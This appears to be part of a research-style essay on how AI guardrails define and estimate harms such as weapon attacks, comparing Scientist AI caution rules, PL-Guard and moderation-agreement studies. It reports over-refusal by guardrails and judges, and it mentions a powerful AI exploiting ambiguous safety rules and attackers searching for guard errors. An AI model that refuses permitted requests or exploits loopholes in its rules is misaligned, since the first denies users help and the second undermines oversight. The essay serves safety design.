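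"Weapon of mass destruction" has more than 50 official definitions, but a designer can remove this kind of disagreement by writing a single definition, H, and giving everyone the same text.

### When readers interpret one rule differently

People can apply the same written definition differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test based on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's definitions, after practising on 100 posts and writing down how to treat the difficult cases. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.813), but they still disagreed on 314 posts, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

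The researchers then compared two ways of giving a policy to general-purpose AI models. The instruction-driven version gave a model Bluesky's rules in varying detail. The example-driven version gave it short definitions and up to ten past decisions for each label. The best model, Gemini 3.5, scored about the same with both on randomly chosen posts, with an F1 of 0.60 from instructions and 0.59 from examples.

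On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached an agreement score of 0.78 (Gwet's AC1) with the full written policy. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 reached 0.82 with examples, but this doesn't show that examples produce more agreement, because the pairs of models are different. Detailed rules about what each label covers increased agreement between most pairs. Explaining the principles behind the policy had little effect and sometimes reduced agreement slightly.

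When models disagreed, they tended to rely on different parts of the policy. For a crude post, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged which model's decision was better in these disagreements. Their agreement with each other was low (kappa = 0.27), so these cases were hard for people too.

Llama Guard 4 largely failed to follow Bluesky's definitions. On the random posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was built from, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept any policy, scored 0.13 and flagged 34% of the posts, although the researchers had found only 2.7% unsafe. These scores are rough because so few posts were unsafe, but Llama Guard 4 also did worse than Llama 4 on the posts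 that Bluesky had moderated and on similar posts that Bluesky had missed.

Readers probably have similar disagreements about when describing a weapon becomes enabling one. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) reports a comparable exercise in which five AI judges sorted prompts into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. Kappa was 0.775 on the collection with the most borderline prompts and reportedly 1.000 on another, where all five judges labeled all 320 prompts "code". But kappa is undefined when every label is the same, because p_e is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The unanimous labels show that those prompts were easy to sort, but are little evidence of whether the judges could find the line between code and knowledge.

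Some apparent differences of interpretation are mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Better rater training should fix this mistake. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The policy didn't clearly address this case, and adding a sentence about it could settle the disagreement.

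Adding a sentence to clarify a definition may also impose one group's values on another. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less did not. A drafter can decide whether suggesting tea counts as medical advice, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy often means taking a side.

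Drafting therefore reduces this kind of disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. The Supreme Court justices in Bond's case had a long statutory definition and undisputed facts, and they still split six to three over whether the definition covered what she did.

### When nobody knows the facts

Readers who agree on a rule can also lack the facts to apply it. Majumdar and colleagues judged each Bluesky post without the conversation around it. A reply that looks rude might be a joke between friends, and rewording the definition of "rude" would not help a reader tell.

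With weapons, the missing fact is often what somebody intended. Take the H adapted from California's law, in which someone releases a toxic chemical to harm people and more than 50 are killed or seriously injured. Suppose that in 2029 a worker at a chemical plant opens a chlorine valve, 60 neighbours are taken ill, and the worker dies. Investigators could disagree about whether H is true for several reasons:

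- One counts only injuries that need surgery, while another counts any overnight hospital stay. They are using different rules, and the designer can prevent this by writing the test into H.
- They all believe that the worker wanted to ruin the company and knew that the neighbours would breathe the gas. They disagree about whether that is releasing it "to harm people". Adding "or knowing that it would probably harm people" settles this case, though others will come up.
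- They can't tell whether the worker opened the valve deliberately or by accident. Nothing the designer writes can recover that fact.

A designer can still reduce the problems caused by missing facts by choosing events that leave plenty of evidence, or by stating how to classify unclear cases. For instance, a release could count as deliberate under H only if an official inquiry finds that it was by the end of 2033. The investigators would then agree, but the predictor would be forecasting the inquiry's findings, which could be wrong about the attack.

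### Whether readers agree more about weapons

Weapons may not be easier to agree on than hate or specialised advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI models judge a chatbot's answers to two groups of questions. One group asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and the other concerned violence, self-harm and crime. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, compares GPT-4o's labels with those of human annotators on a 5% sample. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports how much people agreed when answering ten questions about online comments.

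| Study | Readers | Violence or harmful instructions | Hate | Advice or health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Six AI judges (alpha) | 0.60 | Not separate | −0.04 |
| *IndicSafe* | People and GPT-4o (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| *Rating the Raters* | People (alpha) | 0.70 | 0.66 | Not covered |

Agreement is slightly higher for violence than for hate in every row that includes both. The gap between violence and advice in the first row is very large, but it has partly simple explanations. The chatbot refused most of the violent requests, and refusals are easy to judge. On advice, the judges agreed 74% of the time, yet alpha was slightly below zero because most of them labeled nearly everything safe while Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most answers unsafe. Haiku's explanation was that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all.

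Readers agreed much more on whether the chatbot had refused a violent request, with an alpha of 0.90. A reader can observe whether it refused, which is encouraging for a designer who defines H by deaths.

None of these figures is for weapons alone. The closest is from Oesterling and colleagues, who had five AI models label answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) finds that ShieldGemma is more likely to flag chemical weapons, radiological weapons and explosives than cyberattacks or financial crimes. ShieldGemma agreed less with two other classifiers (kappa of 0.47 and 0.48) than those two did with each other (0.66).

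AILuminate has a weapons category and human raters, so it could have filled this gap. Ghosh and colleagues had three people label each answer in the data they used to train their automatic evaluator, and they used the majority label. In their description of the evaluator, they don't report how often the raters agreed, either overall or for weapons. They name the evaluator's mistakes as the largest source of error they observed in AILuminate's grades, and call for clearer guidelines and more human ratings per answer.

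Experts might agree more than ordinary raters, particularly on dual-use questions, whose answers could serve either research or an attack. For *BioTIER* (2026), 15 specialists with PhDs wrote 542 biology questions, 398 that chatbots should refuse to answer for general users and 144 that they should answer. Each question went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if the experts reached consensus, so their agreement on the finished set is guaranteed. The rate of disagreement before consensus would be more useful, but *BioTIER*'s description of the process doesn't include it. There seems to be no published agreement rate for experts independently judging dual-use questions in biology or chemistry.

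How researchers select cases can affect agreement as much as the subject does. In contrast to *BioTIER*, *Paved with True Intents* (2026) sought out prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong. Its annotators had a kappa of only 0.55, although those who disagreed were usually one step apart on a four-point scale. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), even board-certified psychiatrists could not reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, because they started from different ideas of good treatment.

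AI judges may not solve the problem. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models' answers about hate speech agreed with one another much more than people's did, with an alpha of 0.86. But the models' average agreement with the typical human answer was lower on the hate speech question than on any of the other nine questions, so they seem to apply an interpretation of hate speech that many people don't share.

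All these studies concern texts, but a designer needs to know whether people would agree about events. A fairly small study could test this. The designer could write 100 short descriptions of invented incidents, including the chlorine valve, and ask toxicologists, detectives and lawyers to decide separately which ones satisfy H and why. If kappa were low, the designer could use their reasons to decide which words to change.

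### Disagreement as information

*PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that disagreement between labellers reflects real differences between people and real ambiguity in the task, so datasets should preserve it. Common practice discards much of it. A majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous vote, and Tan and colleagues discarded any text on which their three AI labellers disagreed, because this made their classifier more accurate.

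A probability can express how much readers disagree. A predictor might estimate that 70% of qualified readers would count the chlorine release as deliberate poisoning, and somebody could check this by asking 100 of them. On this view, the probability has a correct value, which depends on the readers as well as the event.

This is a good reply, but the 70% is ambiguous. It might mean that everyone leans towards yes without being sure, or that 70 people are certain of yes and 30 are certain of no. More evidence about the worker would help in the first case but might change nothing in the second. The figure also depends on who is on the panel, so a company could lower its estimated risk by choosing different readers. A designer would do better to have the predictor report uncertainty about the facts separately from readers' disagreement about what the words mean.

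Some disagreements matter much less than others for the guardrail. Suppose the attacks that everyone counts as H have a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Disputed incidents, which only some readers would count, have a further nine-in-a-million chance.

| | Rise in log-odds if disputed incidents don't count | Rise in log-odds if they do |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that doubles the chance of both | 0.69 | 0.69 |
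| An answer that doubles only the chance of disputed incidents | 0 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail withholds the first answer under both readings, even though the readers' estimates of how likely H is differ by a factor of ten. It withholds the second answer under only one of the readings. A designer with limited time for redrafting should therefore start with disputed incidents that a chatbot's answer could make more likely.

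## Whether to write exact rules or leave ordinary language to the predictor

If readers disagree about H, a designer can rewrite it as exact rules, or describe the harm in ordinary words and have the predictor allow for several readings. Exact rules can miss harms that their authors didn't foresee. An ordinary description avoids some of those gaps but can cover harms that nobody meant to include.

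### The case for ordinary language

Bengio and colleagues favour ordinary language in their 2025 Scientist AI proposal. They write that it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every possible case. They compare this to the difficulty of writing laws without loopholes, since people who would profit from getting round a law work hard to satisfy its letter but not its spirit. They expect that a powerful AI could exploit a small ambiguity in a safety rule in the same way.

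In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio also argues against teaching the system about harm from human-labelled examples, because he thinks it could too easily overfit, learning the quirks of the examples instead of the general idea. He proposes that the AI consider every plausible interpretation of harm in light of all human culture, perhaps after a democratic process has described in ordinary language which harms matter. He suggests the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as another possible text.

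The predictor would treat these interpretations much as it treats scientific theories, giving each a probability. For example, it might be 90% sure that "weapon" in a certain document excludes kitchen knives, and still account for the 10% chance that it includes them. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that this protects the system from committing to a wrong interpretation.

The predictor needs a property that the 2026 paper calls "semantic coverage", which means that it never confidently rules out the reading its designers intended unless the data prove that reading wrong. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computation will produce this property. They suggest ways to test for it, such as checking whether the predictor gives the same answer when someone paraphrases or translates a statement.

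Bengio and colleagues list the central step as an open problem, asking how a written safety rule can "be turned into a random variable over which conditional probabilities can be estimated". They would have the predictor learn this translation itself, so exact rules and ordinary language both end up as formal statements. The two approaches differ in whether a person chooses one translation in advance or the predictor keeps several.

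### Refusing on a cautious reading

A predictor with several readings of H still needs a rule for combining them. The 2025 guardrail finds the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an answer violates at least one of them, and rejects the answer if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio describes a stricter ideal in which the AI avoids any action that would cause major harm under even one plausible hypothesis.

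He prefers caution because one kind of error is worse than the other. An AI that takes a mistaken hypothesis seriously will refuse some things it could safely have allowed, but an AI that overlooks the correct hypothesis can be confidently wrong about a catastrophe. To make oversights less likely, he wants the AI to consider every theory that people have written down. For the word "weapon", however, this would bring in dozens of official definitions, including the very broad ones in criminal law.

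Somebody also has to decide which theories count as plausible. The 2024 paper has a precise rule for this, with a setting k between 0 and 1. The system ranks its theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least k times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm from the theories the system kept.

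Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will probably stay in this set if k is small enough. If the true theory had a probability of 0.1 before the system saw any data, and the designer accepts a 5% chance that it ever drops out of the set, k has to be below 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. While the true theory is in the set, the guardrail's estimate can't be lower than the true risk.

A small k can make the system far too cautious, because a simple theory may fit all the data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list this as another open problem and suggest giving the AI a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. For a guardrail, the mentor might be a chemist who answers ordinary questions from the public. The predictor could then lower the probability of any reading that classed those answers as harmful.

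More data about the world may not help much with the meaning of a word. The true theory gains probability over its rivals only when the theories predict different observations. Two readings of "weapon" can lead to the same predictions about events and differ only in what counts as a weapon. No number of news reports about attacks would show which reading the designer meant, so the designer has to clarify it by writing more.

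### PL-Guard turns a policy into rules

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, developed a guardrail with exact rules. They point out that a model which applies a written policy does two jobs at once, because it has to establish the facts and also work out what the policy implies. PL-Guard separates these jobs:

1. A language model translates the policy, once, into predicates (short statements that are true or false) and logical rules that combine them. For their tests, the researchers wrote these by hand with help from GPT-5.5.
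2. The chatbot drafts an answer to the user's question.
3. A model reads the question and the draft, and gives each predicate a probability by comparing its scores for the words "True" and "False".
4. ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probability, calculates how likely each rule is to apply.
5. If any rule about unsafe answers passes 0.5, PL-Guard tells the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. If none does but a rule about needless refusals passes 0.5, it tells the chatbot to answer helpfully. Otherwise the chatbot can keep its draft.

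In one test, the chatbot drafted a refusal when someone asked how to blow up a balloon. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.867 to "the answer refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is harmless". The rule about needless refusals requires both, so ProbLog multiplied the two probabilities to get about 0.54. The chatbot then answered the question.

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on the full XSTest collection, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A separate AI model judged the final answers.

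| Method | Unsafe prompts that got a harmful answer | Safe prompts that got a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the chatbot's prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Judge model that reads the policy | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

The 0.5% is a single prompt. Compared with the judge model, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and refused 23 more safe prompts. That seems a good trade in a test where 44% of the prompts are unsafe. If only one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, PL-Guard would, at the same rates, refuse about 1,700 more safe prompts for each extra harmful answer it prevented.

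The policies in the two middle rows are written in ordinary language, but these rows don't test Bengio and colleagues' proposal, because neither the chatbot nor the judge model keeps a separate probability for each reading of the policy.

The researchers also varied the number of predicates. With 4 predicates, PL-Guard gave harmful answers to 2.0% of unsafe prompts and refused 16.4% of safe ones. The figures were 1.5% and 16.0% with 8 predicates, and 0.5% and 14.4% with 16. Using 24 made no further difference. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that detail helps only up to a point. Even the gain from 4 to 16 amounts to only three unsafe prompts and five safe ones.

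A stronger argument for exact rules is that people can trace an error to its source. In one failure that Chatterji and colleagues describe, a user asked how to get another person's official record, and the chatbot directed them to the right government office. PL-Guard had estimated only a 0.06 probability that the request was harmful. The logic worked correctly, but the facts it received didn't reflect the privacy risk. The researchers could therefore suggest a specific fix, adding predicates about other people's records and the user's authority to see them. They also concede that the answer was arguably safe.

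### Rules about answers and rules about outcomes

PL-Guard's predicates describe requests and answers, such as whether a question is about weapons and whether the reply gives steps. None describes what happens afterwards, so PL-Guard's results are open to the same objection as a classifier's score. Chatterji and colleagues also acknowledge that the underlying probabilities aren't calibrated.

The chatbot could easily refuse to advise the hospital pharmacist about antidotes. One rule treats an answer as unsafe if the question falls under a heading for chemical, biological and medical topics and the answer gives details. If PL-Guard assigned those two conditions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the rule would put the probability that the answer is unsafe at 0.56, and the chatbot would withhold it.

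A designer could write similar rules about outcomes. For instance, H could be true if a single chemical release is deliberate and kills at least 100 people. This definition is clear enough, but multiplying the probabilities of its parts can give a very wrong probability for H.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a deliberate release and a 0.1% chance that some release, deliberate or accidental, kills 100 people. Multiplying these to estimate the probability of H, that a deliberate release kills 100 people, gives one in 100,000. But if half of the releases that deadly would be deliberate, the true probability is one in 2,000, 50 times higher. The designer should use logic to define H and then have the predictor estimate the probability of the whole statement.

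### When a perfect guard is possible

Exact rules can perfectly enforce some policies, such as a ban on certain words. But according to the theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a perfect guard exists only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy.

The proof assumes a language model that can produce any text. Suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a certain text breaks the policy. They can search for a prompt that makes the model produce the text, then give both to the guard, which will classify the text correctly. This procedure is an algorithm for deciding the policy, so a perfect guard cannot exist if no such algorithm is possible.

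An imperfect guard for such a policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only a finite number, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect.

Some policies about the effects of a message fall into this group. For example, a message might tell a reader to run a program and release a poison gas when the program stops. If the reader carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory, a guard would have to know whether the program ever stops to know whether the message leads to harm. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

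The result is easy to overstate. Real readers have limited time and memory and don't follow instructions exactly, and the paper says that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". Real models also stop at some maximum length, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, although the proof doesn't provide a practical way to build it. A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may also rarely make one in practice, because all of them could be on texts that nobody asks for.

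But attackers will look for those texts, so a low average error isn't enough. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden answer half the time. The expected loss per use is then at least 1/2,000 of the damage from such an answer, however well the guard handles everyone else's requests.

A rule that can be enforced perfectly may still define harm poorly, so the theorem doesn't settle whether to use exact rules or ordinary language. If a rule depends on meaning or effect, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* advises writing it as a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and attacker. A guardrail that compares a probability with a threshold already accepts some risk, but its designer would still have to say which users and attackers the estimate assumes.

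### Three readings of "weapon"

The difficulty with ordinary language is easiest to see in numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose a designer defines H as "within a year, the person asking attacks someone with a weapon". The rest of the document is about CBRN weapons, so the predictor thinks "weapon" probably means only those. But it also considers the wider meaning in US criminal law, which includes ordinary bombs, and the literal reading that prosecutors used against Carol Anne Bond, which includes any chemical used to injure someone. Each reading contains the one before it. (The example ignores guns and knives.)

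| Reading of "weapon" | Probability that this reading is right | Chance of H under this reading | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN only | 0.7 | 1 in 10 million | 0.06% |
| Also ordinary bombs | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 17% |
| Also any chemical used to injure | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 83% |

The average, weighted by the probability of each reading, is

0.7 × 0.0000001 + 0.2 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00012

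or about 1.2 in 10,000. This is 1,200 times the chance of a CBRN attack, and 83% of it comes from the reading that the predictor considers least likely.

The most cautious reading gives 1 in 1,000. When readings are nested like this, the widest is always the most cautious, because a wider definition can't be less likely to be met. The 2025 rule, which is based on whether an answer violates at least one plausible reading, also gives 1 in 1,000, since any attack that counts under a narrower reading also counts under the widest. The two methods can differ when the readings cover different events. If three readings never overlapped and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being met, the most cautious reading would still give 1 in 1,000, but the chance of violating at least one would be 3 in 1,000.

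Both cautious methods depend heavily on which readings count as plausible. If we treat the readings as theories and apply the 2024 rule, a k of 0.05 keeps all three and gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000. A k of 0.15 drops the widest and gives 1 in 10,000. A k of 0.3 keeps only the CBRN reading and gives 1 in 10 million.

With a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000, averaging would make the guardrail refuse everything this person asked, including tomorrow's weather, and so would either cautious method if it kept all three readings. The newer rule avoids this by comparing answering with abstaining, but it has a different problem. Consider two answers:

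- The nerve-agent answer corrects a mistake in someone's method and makes a CBRN attack 100 times more likely.
- The cleaning-product answer explains which products burn the skin. It adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that the user injures someone with a chemical, and has no effect on bombs or CBRN weapons.

| Method | Rise in log-odds from the nerve-agent answer | Rise in log-odds from the cleaning-product answer |
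|---|---|---|
| CBRN reading only | 4.6 | 0 |
| Average of the three readings | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| At least one reading violated | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Largest rise under any reading | 4.6 | 0.69 |

A guardrail that averages the readings and uses a threshold of 0.5 releases the nerve-agent answer and withholds the advice about cleaning products. Checking whether each answer violates at least one reading gives the same two decisions. The common harms hide the change in the rare one, as ordinary explosives did when they shared a category with biological weapons.

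This is a problem for the 2026 design. Bengio and colleagues write that if the predictor takes a hazardous reading into account, that reading pushes the estimate toward withholding "on its own". Here it pushes the estimate that way by only 0.08, because their formula uses a single probability for H.

The designer could instead make the comparison separately under each reading and act on the largest rise. This would stop the nerve-agent answer, but it would also withhold the cleaning-product answer, which most people would want for their own safety.

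### What a drafter can do

The simplest remedy is to add exclusions to H, stating that ordinary explosives and minor injuries from chemicals don't count. To find out which exclusions are necessary, the designer could describe incidents to the predictor and ask whether each would make H true. In the example, the predictor should give a probability of 0.3 for a pressure-cooker bomb, which counts under two of the readings, and 0.1 for chemicals smeared on a mailbox. If those numbers remain well above zero after redrafting, the wording is still unclear.

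Exclusions have to be very clear to work. Suppose the new sentence raises the probability of the CBRN reading to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others. The widest reading still supplies 90% of the average. The nerve-agent answer now raises the log-odds by 0.64, so the guardrail withholds it, but the cleaning-product answer raises them by the same amount. The widest reading's probability would have to fall below about one in 10,000 for it to contribute less than the CBRN reading.

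A careless exclusion can also open a loophole. If H excluded "chemicals with ordinary industrial uses", it would miss an attack with a stolen cylinder of chlorine. If H instead excluded attacks that kill fewer than ten people, it would leave out the mailbox example but still include the chlorine attack.

A better fix for the example is to split the category into several events, each with its own threshold. The following table uses three events that don't overlap.

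| Within a year, the person asking... | Threshold | Rise from the nerve-agent answer | Rise from the cleaning-product answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks someone with a CBRN weapon | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| attacks someone with an ordinary bomb | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| injures someone with another chemical | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

The guardrail withholds an answer that reaches the threshold for any event, so it stops the nerve-agent answer and releases the one about cleaning products. Log-odds don't measure how bad an event is, so the thresholds have to reflect severity. A threshold of 0.1 lets an answer multiply the odds of a CBRN attack by at most about 1.1, while a threshold of 2 lets it multiply the odds of a chemical injury by up to 7.4. A designer who finds the threshold of 2 too permissive could lower it, and one who thinks minor injuries are a matter for the police could drop chemical injury as an event.

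Splitting one event into three raises the number of estimates for each answer from two to six, and each event needs its own limit on the total effect of many answers. Every extra event also adds another chance to refuse by mistake. If each comparison wrongly blocked 1% of harmless answers, and the errors were independent, three events would block about 3% and 50 events about 39%. It therefore makes sense to separate two harms only if one is much rarer or much worse than the other.

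A set of exact events would also miss a weapon that nobody had thought of. The designer could cover this with one more event in ordinary language, such as "the person asking deliberately kills at least 100 people by any other means". Readers may still disagree about what "deliberately" covers, but requiring 100 deaths keeps minor injuries out of the estimate even if the word is read broadly.
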